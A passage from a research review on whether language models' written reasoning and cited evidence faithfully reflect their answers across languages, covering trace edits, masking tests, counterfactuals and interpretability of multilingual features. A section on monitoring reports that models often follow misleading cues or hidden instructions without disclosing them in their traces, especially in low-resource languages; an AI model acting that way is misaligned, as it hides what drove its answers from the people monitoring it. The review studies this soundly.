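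They edited each trace in four ways: keeping only the first third, replacing every character with a dot, changing one word to its opposite, and rewriting the first three quarters before letting the model finish. A larger model made the last two kinds of edit. If z is the probability the model gives its original answer before the edit, and z′ is the probability afterwards, the main measure is

dependence = log z − log z′

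This measure compares probabilities by their ratio, so halving the probability gives a dependence of 0.69 whether it falls from 0.98 to 0.49 or from 0.80 to 0.40. The difference between the probabilities would be larger in the first case, only because the model was more confident at the start. Resck and colleagues also calculated that difference and recorded whether another option became the most likely answer.

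They then estimated how average dependence changes when a language has ten times as much text, allowing for differences between models and subjects. A negative slope means dependence is higher in languages with less text.

| Edit | Slope on knowledge questions | Slope on reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first third kept | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| Every character replaced with a dot | −0.15 | 0.08 |
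| One word changed to its opposite | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| First three quarters rewritten | −0.22 | −0.03 |

The slope was significantly negative for every edit except the first on knowledge questions, but for none of the edits on reasoning questions. The significance test compared each slope with those from all 40,320 possible ways of assigning the eight resource levels to the languages, counting how many were at least as extreme.

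The individual answers show the same contrast. Among knowledge questions to which a model gave usable answers in both English and Yoruba, changing one word altered only the Yoruba answer in 80 cases and only the English answer in 9. Among reasoning questions, the figures were 73 and 40.

Resck and colleagues also measured separately how often an edit to the reasoning affected the answer's probability and by how much. On knowledge questions, changing one word affected the probability of 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, but the size of the effect did not vary significantly with a language's resource level. They conclude that models rely on their reasoning for more answers in low-resource languages, but not more heavily for each answer.

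The 35% is the share of answers whose probability fell by about 1% or more, for example from 0.90 to 0.89, whether or not the answer itself changed. On questions about world religions, where the trend was strongest, changing one word altered the answer itself about 10% of the time in Yoruba and 2% in English.

The 1% threshold also makes effects easier to detect when a model is less certain. If an edit halves the odds of the original answer, a probability of 0.999 falls to 0.998, which doesn't count as an effect, while 0.90 falls to 0.82, which does. In English, 93% of answers had a probability above 0.99, compared with 63% in Yoruba. The same influence from the trace could therefore produce a higher percentage in Yoruba.

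Resck and colleagues conclude that confidence also explains much of the trend in average dependence for knowledge questions. For one-word mistakes, adding the probability of the final answer to the calculation removed 87% of the slope. That figure is imprecise because confidence and resource level rise together across only eight languages. In a separate check that grouped answers by confidence, the slope shrank only from −0.16 to −0.14. Confidence can't explain why the trend is stronger for knowledge questions than for reasoning questions, because it rose with resource level at almost the same rate for both.

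### How well the hypothesis holds up

The results depend heavily on the languages with the fewest usable answers. The models produced both a trace and an answer in the required format for 97% of English questions but only 35% of Yoruba ones. Aya did so for only 4% of Yoruba questions. The usable Yoruba answers were right only 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The edits were also less precise in some languages. The editing model changed a single word, as instructed, in 67% of English traces and about half of Bengali and Swahili ones. In some Swahili cases it rewrote or cut most of the trace. A bigger edit is likely to have a bigger effect on the answer, even if the model being tested depends on its traces equally in every language.

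Resck and colleagues checked for both problems. These are some of their results for one-word mistakes, where the last column shows how much lower the slope was on knowledge questions than on reasoning questions:

| Check | Slope on knowledge questions | Difference from reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | −0.16 | −0.17 |
| Controlling for how much the edit changed the trace | −0.08 | −0.13 |
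| Correct answers only | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Single-word edits only | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| At least 30 usable answers in each group | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Without Aya and Llama | −0.06 | −0.06 |

Every figure is still negative, but most are half the original size or less. In the last three rows, the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions is no longer statistically significant. The best evidence for this difference comes from replacing the trace with dots, which needs no editing model. For that edit, the difference was significant in 19 of 21 versions of the analysis.

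The results also differed between models. On knowledge questions, the answers of Aya, Gemma and Llama clearly tended to depend more on the written reasoning in languages with less text. Qwen, which gave more usable Yoruba answers than the other models, showed no such trend on the main measure.

Models depended much more on the trace in languages where they were less confident, with a correlation of −0.97 between confidence and dependence for one-word mistakes on knowledge questions. Within each language, however, less confident answers depended on the trace no more than the others did, which is a further difficulty for the explanation. Resck and colleagues argue that this is expected if the lack of knowledge applies to the language as a whole.

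That argument is not fully convincing. The hypothesis is about whether a model can recall a particular answer, and that varies between questions in the same language. A model knows some facts about world religions in English but not others, so its English answers should depend more on the trace when it doesn't know the fact.

The problem may be that Resck and colleagues measured the model's confidence after it had written its trace, when it was nearly always sure of its answer. Its confidence before writing anything would be a better guide to what it could recall. They accept that their results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't establish the mechanism.

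These results are consistent with the maths experiments, which suggest only that some of the larger models treat English differently. Among the other languages, R1-Qwen-32B's copying rates followed no clear order by resource level: 43% in German, 59% in Chinese, 60% in Swahili and 40% in Telugu. For reasoning questions, Resck and colleagues likewise found no increase in dependence as resources fell.

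### Asking another model to judge the trace

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Persian Classification Tasks* (2026), Yazdani and colleagues instead used a language model to judge reasoning traces written for text classification tasks. According to Resck and colleagues' summary, faithfulness varied more with the dataset and the model than with the language of the prompt.

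This does not necessarily conflict with the evidence that faithfulness depends on language, because the judge assessed whether a trace appeared to support the answer, not whether the model had used it. A model could choose a category immediately and then write an equally convincing justification in English or Persian. The judge would rate both traces as faithful, even though deleting them would not change either answer.

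Judges may also be poor at this narrower task. *C2-Faith* (2026) presents a benchmark for language models as judges and says it is unclear whether they can reliably tell a trace that supports its answer from one that only sounds plausible. Ovalle and colleagues' automatic reader, for instance, often disagreed with their human readers. The Persian study is therefore better evidence of how convincing the traces look than of what produced the answers.

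### Depending on a trace and disclosing what influenced it

Even a perfect test of whether an answer depends on the written reasoning would not show what that reasoning omits. Suppose a bank's prompt includes a note that the branch manager wants an application refused. The model writes about the applicant's low income and refuses the loan. When an experimenter replaces this reasoning with dots, the model grants the loan, so the refusal depended on the reasoning. But the note may have led the model to focus on income, and a customer who reads the reasoning will not learn that the note existed.

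The reverse is also possible. A trace could mention the manager's note even if the model would have refused the loan without writing any reasoning. The trace would then disclose the note's influence, although the answer did not depend on the trace.

Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, found that models in 13 languages rarely disclosed a misleading cue they had followed, with the worst results in low-resource languages. Answers in those languages could still depend more on the trace, because a trace can influence an answer without mentioning the cue. In Zaman and Srivastava's English experiment, traces that never mentioned a hint still made the hinted answer more likely.

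Resck and colleagues suggest that reading traces to monitor a model may be most informative in low-resource languages. For knowledge questions, this may be true if the reader is looking for mistakes, because a false statement in a Yoruba trace is more likely to have affected the answer than the same statement in an English one. But when a model follows a hidden instruction or a misleading hint, the trace often doesn't mention it. In Yoruba, the unmentioned instruction or hint may have shaped every step of a trace that the answer does depend on.

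## Deleting the evidence a model cites

Editing a trace tests whether an answer depends on what the model wrote. Researchers can also edit the question. Suppose a model refuses a loan and cites the words "two missed payments" from the application. An experimenter can remove those words and ask again. If the model still refuses, those words weren't necessary for the refusal. The test also works on a model that writes no trace and only explains its answer briefly.

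Experimenters usually mask the cited words, which means replacing them with a meaningless marker. They then mask everything else instead. This gives two scores between 0 and 1:

comprehensiveness = answers that change without the cited words / all answers

sufficiency = answers that stay the same with only the cited words / all answers

High comprehensiveness means that the model usually needed the words it cited to reach its answer, and high sufficiency means that those words were usually enough. Some studies instead measure how much the answer's probability falls. In those studies, a lower sufficiency score is better.

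A low comprehensiveness score doesn't prove that a citation is false. Suppose the application mentions both a low income and two missed payments, either of which would lead the model to refuse. If the model cites only the income, masking it won't change the answer, because the missed payments are still there. The income may still have influenced the decision, so the citation may be incomplete rather than false.

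### Explaining a Hindi text in English

Companies often want English reports on messages that customers write in other languages. *Lost in Interpretation* describes a Hindi-speaking bank customer who writes that a payment has left their account but has not arrived. Models sometimes summarised this in English as a failed transaction, which hides that the money is missing.

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues compared three conditions: an English text with an English explanation, a text in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali with an explanation in the same language, and that same non-English text with an English explanation. They had Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B do natural language inference, check claims against passages, and classify hate speech.

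For each text, the model chose a label, copied one to three phrases as evidence and wrote a short explanation. It copied the evidence in the language of the text even when it explained itself in English, so the researchers could run the same masking test in every condition. These are some of Qwen's results for inference:

| Text and explanation | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Overlap with human evidence |
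|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, explained in English | 0.847 | 0.657 | 0.312 | 0.595 |
| Hindi, explained in Hindi | 0.811 | 0.719 | 0.253 | 0.417 |
| Hindi, explained in English | 0.806 | 0.461 | 0.387 | 0.467 |
| Bengali, explained in Bengali | 0.794 | 0.488 | 0.398 | 0.375 |
| Bengali, explained in English | 0.789 | 0.419 | 0.451 | 0.507 |
| Chinese, explained in Chinese | 0.823 | 0.577 | 0.341 | 0.597 |
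| Chinese, explained in English | 0.819 | 0.507 | 0.409 | 0.516 |

Masking the evidence Qwen cited changed about 72% of its Hindi answers when it explained them in Hindi, but only 46% when it explained them in English. Instructing it to explain in English barely changed its accuracy.

The last column compares the model's evidence with words that people had used to justify the correct label:

overlap = 2 × words in both / (words the model cited + words people cited)

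In Bengali, overlap rose from 0.375 to 0.507 while comprehensiveness fell. Banerjee and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness.

The rise in overlap is not a general rule. Qwen's overlap fell in Chinese, and on the fact-checking task it fell in Chinese for both models. Across the 24 combinations of task, language and model, it rose in 16. The other two measures were far more regular. Switching to English explanations lowered comprehensiveness and raised sufficiency in all 24. These are the average changes over the four languages:

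| Task and model | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, Qwen | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.03 |
| Inference, Llama | −0.07 | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Fact checking, Qwen | −0.37 | +0.22 | +0.02 |
| Fact checking, Llama | −0.10 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Hate speech, Qwen | −0.10 | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Hate speech, Llama | −0.07 | +0.05 | −0.01 |

On hate speech, overlap rose in four cases and fell in four, so no gain in plausibility offset the loss of comprehensiveness. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that slang and culturally specific insults get lost when a model explains itself in English. In one Chinese example, a writer uses a slur, calls the group trash and says they should get out of the city. When Llama explained its verdict in Chinese, it cited the slur and the word "trash", and masking them lowered the verdict from hate speech to merely offensive. When it explained in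 English, it cited "trash" and the demand to leave, but not the slur. Masking the words it cited in English left the verdict unchanged, apparently because the slur was enough for it.

Translation errors can't explain the drop in comprehensiveness, because the model read the same translated text in both conditions. Prompt wording doesn't explain it either, since rewording the prompt five ways changed Qwen's scores on the inference task by only about 0.03, compared with the drop of 0.26 in Hindi. Asking for the explanation before the evidence also made little difference.

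The overlap figures are less reliable. For the inference task, people had written free-form English explanations, which the researchers translated and searched for words that also appeared in the text. In Arabic, the search missed the link between "the rain" and a verb meaning "it was raining", and it matched only 47% of the words in the human explanations. Bilingual readers' ratings of how convincing the explanations were had a correlation of 0.67 with overlap. But Banerjee and colleagues report only this correlation, not whether readers found the English explanations more convincing on average.

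### Whether the English explanations are only summaries

Banerjee and colleagues recommend treating English explanations as summaries for the reader rather than records of the decision. They argue that the evidence becomes more self-contained, as shown by higher sufficiency, but less necessary, as shown by lower comprehensiveness.

The idea that the cited evidence summarizes the text fits some results better than others. On Hindi fact checking, Qwen's comprehensiveness fell from 0.579 to 0.101 and its sufficiency rose from 0.334 to 0.612. The evidence it cited was usually enough for its answer but seldom necessary, as expected of a good summary of a text with several relevant passages. On Hindi inference, sufficiency rose only to 0.387. The cited evidence was a poor summary there, because the task has three labels and a random guess would match the original answer about a third of the time.

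All 24 results could also be explained another way: the instruction to explain in English might make the model less likely to change its answer when any words are masked. Comprehensiveness would then fall and sufficiency would rise, even if the model cited the same words. The researchers could have ruled this out by masking the same number of random words in each condition, but they did not.

Banerjee and colleagues' main example leaves the same doubt. It is a pair of Hindi sentences. The first says that it was raining, so she took an umbrella and left the house, and the second says that she used an umbrella because of the rain. When Qwen explained its answer in Hindi, it cited "it was raining" and "took an umbrella", and masking both phrases changed its answer. When it explained in English, it cited only the rain, and masking that did not change its answer. They infer that the umbrella probably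 decided the answer, but the first test masked two phrases and the second masked only one. Masking the umbrella alone, under both the Hindi and English instructions, would show whether it was decisive.

The example is also meant to illustrate evidence that looks better to people but matters less, yet its overlap with the human evidence fell from 0.67 to 0.50. The estimate of how common such cases are also has a problem. Its categories add up to a fall in comprehensiveness in 63% of Qwen's inference cases. But each case scores either 0 or 1, and on average only 61% scored 1 before the switch to English, so at most 61% could have fallen.

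The masking test also covers only the phrases the model copied. The model could mention a fact in its explanation without copying it, or copy the right phrase and misdescribe its role. The results show that the reporting language affects which evidence a model cites, or how masking changes its answers, but they are weaker evidence that the English prose misstates the decision.

### Masked text and random words

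A text full of markers in place of deleted words is unlike anything people write, so a model may change its answer because the text is damaged rather than because a particular word is missing. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) gives this as the main weakness of tests that delete words.

On the inference task, a model that answered "neutral" whenever a text was damaged could score 0.67 for comprehensiveness and 0.33 for sufficiency, whatever evidence it cited. It would get these scores if its original answers were divided evenly among the three labels. Qwen scored 0.66 and 0.31 for English texts, and 0.72 and 0.25 for Hindi texts explained in Hindi. Its comprehensiveness scores look respectable, but a model could get similar scores with evidence chosen at random.

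Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, address this by comparing the important words with random ones. In their example, a model is 78% sure that "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is a positive review. With no text at all it is 50% sure, and with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" it is 72% sure. The share of the signal that the two words preserve is

(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

They repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of words. If "gorgeous" and "seductive" beat 46 of the 50, their win rate is 92%. Random words would have a win rate of about 50%.

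The result depends heavily on whether researchers delete the other words or replace them. On short film reviews, the words that got the most attention from GPT-2, an early language model, had a win rate of about 60% when the researchers deleted the rest, but only 13% when they replaced the rest with markers. On inference, the win rate for Llama-3.2-3B was 86.4% with deletion, much better than random, but 42.6%, slightly worse than random, when the researchers filled the gaps with words from other examples. Banerjee and colleagues used markers throughout, so their results might also change with another removal method.

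These results may not hold for larger models. The two models tested are almost the same size, yet the average drop in comprehensiveness on fact checking was nearly four times as large for Qwen as for Llama. A larger model might also reconstruct the deleted words more easily, which would lower comprehensiveness in every language without making its citations less accurate.

Tests on larger models also need a random baseline. Basu and Chakraborty ran 120 tests on reasoning steps with ten larger models. The usual scores disagreed with the comparison with random steps in 53 tests, and in 49 of those only the usual score was favourable. For Llama-70B on film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.86, but the chosen steps beat random ones only 20% of the time.

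### Calculating which words matter

Researchers can calculate which words affected a model's answer from its internal values or by changing the text, rather than by asking the model. If the words that matter in a Hindi sentence correspond to those that matter in its English translation, this would support the hypothesis that the model uses the same computation for both languages.

An early test suggested that models usually give different reasons in different languages. In *Do Multi-Lingual Pre-trained Language Models Reveal Consistent Token Attributions in Different Languages?* (2021), Wang, Zhang and colleagues calculated how much each word contributed to the predictions of mBERT, XLM and XLM-R. They then matched the important words in an English sentence with those in its translation, giving more credit for words with similar meanings. Identical sentences scored 1, but on inference the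 best score between English and another language was 0.35, and the score for Arabic was about 0.2.

Those scores are hard to interpret because the program weights each match by the similarity it calculates between the two words. If it gave perfect translations a similarity of 0.5, two sentences with the same important words would score only about 0.5. The five tested versions of the models also got almost identical scores within each language, from 0.19 to 0.21 in Arabic and from 0.34 to 0.35 in Chinese. This suggests that the scores depended more on how the program compared words than on how the models used them.

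A year later, Zaman and Belinkov turned the comparison into a test of faithfulness. The test avoids damaged text because translations are ordinary sentences. If the English sentence contains "8pm" and the German one "20 Uhr", they add up the importance of the two German words and compare the total with the importance of "8pm". They do this for the whole sentence and calculate the correlation between the English and German word rankings.

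One study used mBERT and XLM-R to compare English with Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. The average correlation was 0.72 for one method of calculating word importance. Changing only how that method combined the many numbers representing each word into a single score lowered the correlation to 0.06. The models and sentences were the same, so a low correlation can come from the calculation and does not show that the model relies on different words in different languages.

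A high correlation doesn't prove faithfulness either. A method that always gave names the most importance would agree well across translations, even if the model ignored names. Zaman and Belinkov's test also relies on Jacovi and Goldberg's assumption that similar inputs should have similar explanations, so it would give a low score to an accurate method if the model processed the two languages differently.

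Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, compared multilingual models with models trained on a single language. They divided each score by the score for random words, so 1 means no better than chance. For French, comprehensiveness was 1.51 with a French-only model and 1.06 with the multilingual XLM-R. But mBERT, a smaller multilingual model, scored higher than its French-only counterpart, 1.26 to 1.06. Zhao and Aletras conclude that importance scores become less faithful as multilingual models get larger. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only two multilingual models, which also differ in training text and vocabulary. The differences also mostly disappeared with a gentler test that altered each word in proportion to its importance.

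*ICE* extends the comparison with random words to recent models. These are some of Basu and Chakraborty's win rates for classifying opinions as positive or negative, using the fifth of the words that received the most attention from each model:

| Model and treatment of the other words | French | German | Hindi | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, deleted | 63% | 83% | 50% | 61% | 57% |
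| Qwen2.5-7B, replaced | 62% | 70% | 51% | 56% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, deleted | 81% | 39% | 45% | 49% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, replaced | 82% | 35% | 35% | 37% | 45% |

In Hindi, the chosen words did no better than random ones for either model. Llama had its best result in French and one of its worst in German, so having plenty of training text in a language does not guarantee a good score.

However, the texts in each language came from a different collection, and the French film reviews may have been easier to judge from a few words than the German customer comments. To check, Basu and Chakraborty translated 200 English film reviews into French and German. GPT-2's win rate was 36.6 points higher in German than in French on the original collections (52.4% against 15.8%), but 3.5 points higher in French on the translated reviews (37.6% against 34.1%).

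The 15.8% figure is doubtful because another table in the paper lists 49.0% for what appears to be the same test. Whichever figure is right, the results on the translated reviews are not evidence that the method works much better in one language than in the other. Basu and Chakraborty therefore decline to rank languages and attribute the results to the combination of model, language, texts and method. Banerjee and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the text the same and changing only the language of the explanation.

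### Deleting documents and reasoning steps

The same approach works on longer passages. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) gave Gemma-3-27B questions that needed two documents, sometimes in different languages. One question was which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in a film. An English document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and a French one says that Temple was chief of protocol.

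The researchers also asked the model about each step separately. When the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language, the model failed the first step but passed the second in 33% of the cases where its final answer was correct, compared with 16% when everything was in Chinese. For English questions, the shares were 12% when at least one document was in another language and 7% when everything was in English.

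In these cases, the researchers removed words from each document and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. The first document accounted for at least a third of the total effect, so a model can use information that it fails to state when asked.

Part of this result follows from the choice of questions, because Meng and colleagues had already discarded any that the models could answer with one document missing, so the first document had to matter. Some of the failures may come from scoring, because Gemma sometimes answered Chinese and Arabic questions in the wrong language. If it named the actress in the wrong script, the scoring program could have marked a correct first step as a failure.

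In *What Really Counts?*, Ferrao, Basar and colleagues (2025) studied maths problems and calculated the importance of each reasoning step instead of each input word. They removed different combinations of steps from Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers and measured how the probability of its final answer changed. In English, French, German, Chinese and Bengali, the last step was most often the most important. Importance rose most steeply towards the end in Bengali, especially when the answer was wrong.

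They question whether the reasoning is faithful because of the emphasis on the last step. But that step usually contains the final calculation, so removing it should affect the answer even if the model used every earlier step to get there. The Bengali result is also very uncertain. The model solved only 3.6% of the Bengali problems (9 out of 250) and wrote about one step on average, which makes it hard to measure a trend from the first step to the last.

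Ferrao and colleagues also changed the questions in a small experiment with eight problems per language. In one problem, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. They changed "buys" to "does not buy", so the correct answer dropped from eleven to five. With edits like this, the model got only two of the eight problems right, and it often gave the answer to the original question. These edits showed that the model often failed to take account of a sentence's meaning, whereas deleting the sentence would have shown only whether the model needed it.

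### Edits that change the answer

A counterfactual example is a text edited as little as possible to change the model's answer. For the refused loan, it might be the same application with no missed payments. If the model grants that loan, the applicant learns that the missed payments affected the decision. Unlike a masked text, the edited application is one that somebody could have sent.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three models rewrite texts in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili to change their labels. Each model picked the words most likely to affect the label, found replacements and rewrote the text. The researchers then checked whether a separate classifier based on multilingual BERT gave the new version a different label. They also had the models edit the English text and translate the result.

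These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B on natural language inference. Similarity compares the meaning of the edited text with that of the original in the same language, and has a maximum of 1:

| Language | Labels changed by direct edits | Similarity | Labels changed by translated edits | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.9% | 0.84 | | |
| Spanish | 44.7% | 0.86 | 50.0% | 0.77 |
| German | 42.3% | 0.87 | 47.6% | 0.76 |
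| Hindi | 41.3% | 0.85 | 44.7% | 0.71 |
| Arabic | 36.9% | 0.86 | 45.1% | 0.70 |
| Swahili | 34.4% | 0.89 | 44.8% | 0.34 |

Direct edits worked best in English and worst in Swahili. This pattern didn't hold for sorting sentences by topic, where Llama's edits changed 91.2% of labels in Swahili and 87.3% in English.

Translated edits changed more labels in every language in the table, but they are poor explanations. In Swahili, similarity fell from 0.89 to 0.34, so the translation altered far more than the few words the model had edited. Some labels may have changed only because the classifier was given a different translation. Translating the unedited English text the same way would show how many.

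When the models edited each language directly, they made similar changes in English, German and Spanish, often to corresponding words, and rather different ones in Arabic and Swahili. Some edits failed because the models returned the original text unchanged, which happened 6.7% of the time on average in the topic task. In other cases the models only added a "not", which often didn't change the label. They also sometimes wrote in the wrong language, more often when editing Arabic and Swahili than the European languages.

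The similar edits in European languages show that the models made similar predictions about what would change the classifier's label. They don't show that the classifier relied on the same words in each language, since about half or more of the inference edits failed to change its label. They also don't show whether Llama's explanations of its own answers are faithful, because Llama was explaining another model. To test that, the researchers would have to ask Llama which change to a Hindi text would reverse its own answer, make the change, and ask for its answer again.

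## What the model's internals show

Every test described so far changes the text of a model's input and compares its outputs. These comparisons can't directly show whether the model uses the same computation for a Hindi question and its English translation. Researchers with access to the model's parameters can examine that computation.

### How researchers read and change internal activity

A language model represents each word fragment as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, often a few dozen, and each layer adjusts the numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every fragment in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to choose the next fragment.

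A method known as the logit lens applies that final conversion early:

probabilities at layer l = softmax(W × norm(h_l))

Here h_l is the list of numbers at layer l, norm rescales it, W gives every fragment in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the question was in Chinese and the most probable fragment at layer 20 is "Ottawa", the activity at that point is close to what would make the model write the English name.

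However, the lens can only produce word fragments. It would show even an idea that belonged to no language as the nearest fragment, which is likely to be English in a model trained mostly on English. The title of *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) raises this doubt about models' supposed internal language.

Another approach is to train a second network to represent the model's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as smallness or the French language. Researchers can then trace which features influence which others as the model produces an answer.

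Reading a model's internal activity can show that information is present, but the model may not be using it. Researchers test whether it is by altering the activity and checking whether the output changes. In activation patching, they copy part of the activity from one prompt's run into another's. In steering, they add a list of numbers to the activity to push the model towards a topic. For example, to push it towards love, they can add the average activity for sentences about love minus the average for sentences about hate. They can also switch individual features on or off.

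### Three stages

Studies using these methods have converged on a rough account of how a model answers a simple question in another language. The early layers process the input language, the middle layers use concepts that are largely shared across languages, and the late layers produce words in the output language.

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) traced these stages in LLaMA2-7B, a 32-layer model, using questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?" in 12 languages. They measured how similar the model's activity was for different pairs of questions. Around layer 9, the activity began to diverge for questions that asked for different things, such as a capital and an official language. From about layer 12, it also diverged for questions about the capitals of different countries. For the same question in two languages, it stayed similar until layer 28, when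 the model began to turn the answer into a word in the right language.

Similar activity across languages is only a correlation. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether languages share concepts inside a small European model, EuroLLM-1.7B, by patching its activity. In one example, the model was translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers replaced its activity for that word with the average activity from translations of "mill" between other languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian. The model wrote "moulin", the French for "mill". None of the averaged translations involved French, so the model must have been able to express in French a concept it had represented while working in other languages.

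They repeated this with 256 pairs of nouns. For most combinations of languages, the patched model produced the substituted word at least as accurately as when it translated that word normally. Some of the improvement came from a change in behaviour rather than better translation. For instance, the unpatched model sometimes copied the French word "coin" into English when it should have written "corner". The shared concepts appeared early in training, but how well the method worked depended on the language and how much of it was in the training data.

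### The opposite of "small" in three languages

The hypothesis of a shared computation predicts that an intervention that changes an answer in English should also change it in Chinese. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, for one very simple question. They asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, found the features involved, and replaced one group at a time:

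| Features replaced | Replacement | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Opposite" | "Synonym" | A synonym of "small", in the language of the question |
| "Small" | "Hot" | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the question |
| Language of the question | Another language | The opposite of "small", in the other language |

The replacement features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts, yet they worked in all three languages. This is good causal evidence that the model separates the task, the word the task applies to, and the language of the answer.

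The features were only partly shared. Of the 27 that the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in the simplified diagrams for all three. The researchers also had to strengthen the synonym features to about four times their normal level before the answer changed. These prompts are among the method's successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say it gives them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try.

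Researchers compared the features active in a model as it processed whole paragraphs and their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Results from small models may therefore understate the sharing in large ones.

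### Whether the middle stage is English

Researchers disagree about whether the shared stage is neutral between languages or really a form of English. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that it is a form of English. They had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in an earlier layer. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, the English words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before the French ones, but this did not happen with the small grammatical words.

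For Mandarin, the share of words with an English equivalent in an earlier layer was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Aya, which had the lowest share, was trained on the most languages of the four. Mandarin gives the clearest figures because it has no words spelled the same as in English. In Dutch, "water" would count as English even if the earlier layer held the Dutch word.

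Schut and colleagues used steering as a causal test. To make a model mention animals in a French sentence, they added activity derived from either English or French sentences about animals. The English version generally worked better, even though both the prompt and the output were in French. They argue that in a language-neutral space, the source language should make little difference.

I think this test is stronger evidence that the languages share a stage than that the shared stage is English. Activity from English sentences could steer French output only if the two languages had something in common inside the model. English might work best only because the model was trained on more English and represents its words more precisely, which makes the steering signal less noisy.

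In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied the question by controlling the training data. They trained small models, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They trained another model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

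They then scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

score = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

where each p is one language's share of the texts in which the feature was active. A feature that is active equally often in all five languages scores 1, one that is active equally often in just two scores 0.43, and one that is active in a single language scores 0. In every 12-layer model, average scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The model without English had the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. A shared middle stage evidently doesn't require English.

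In a causal test, the researchers switched off the late-layer features for one language and switched on those for another. This made the right word in the new language much more likely, though getting the model to choose it usually took further adjustments. The result supports the idea that a separate final stage handles the output language. It doesn't show that the middle-layer features serve the same function in every language, and the printed example comes from a model whose training data included English. For the model trained without English, the only evidence is that the same features are active.

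Counting features that are active in several languages can greatly overstate how much of the working computation is shared. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found 22 features in Gemma 2 that were consistently active when the model began a translation, in all four language combinations they tested. They then doubled each feature's activity or set it to zero. Only one feature improved translations in all four combinations when doubled and worsened them when set to zero. They report the same result for Gemma 3, though by their own figures six other features there also had effects in the expected directions in all four combinations, mostly much smaller ones.

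The two sides partly measure different things. Schut and colleagues asked which language's words the activity most resembles, while Harrasse and colleagues asked whether the same features are active across languages. A feature could be active in every language and still be closest to an English word. Lindsey and colleagues describe roughly this pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the middle features are multilingual but have stronger direct links to English output, so English is the default unless other features override it.

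The readouts also vary by model. Wang and colleagues found mostly English words in the middle and upper layers of LLaMA2, whose training text was 89.7% English. In BLOOM, whose training text was 31.3% English, they found a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other languages. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports that in a model listening to English recordings, 52.6% of the leading words in the middle layers were English and 38.5% were Chinese.

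English can appear in a model's intermediate layers even when the target language is closely related to English. In *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), the target language was Norwegian Nynorsk, and the probability of English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33.

The most plausible reading is that models have a middle stage shared across languages, but that it is not strictly neutral because its shape depends on the training data, which biases it towards English in most models. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained on English alone with models trained on English and one other language. The second language changed how the models arranged English concepts such as "wedding dress" in relation to one another, and this change was larger than the differences between separately trained English-only models.

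Even if the middle stage leans towards English, that doesn't give the model an accurate English account of what happens there. When Banerjee and colleagues had models explain non-English texts in English, the evidence the models cited usually became less necessary for their answers.

### Grammar in 29 languages

Opposites and capital cities have the same meaning in every language, which may make them unusually easy to share across languages. Grammar is a harder case because its rules differ between languages. Spanish changes the verb between "I speak" (hablo) and "she speaks" (habla), Swedish uses "talar" for both, and English adds an ending only in the third person singular.

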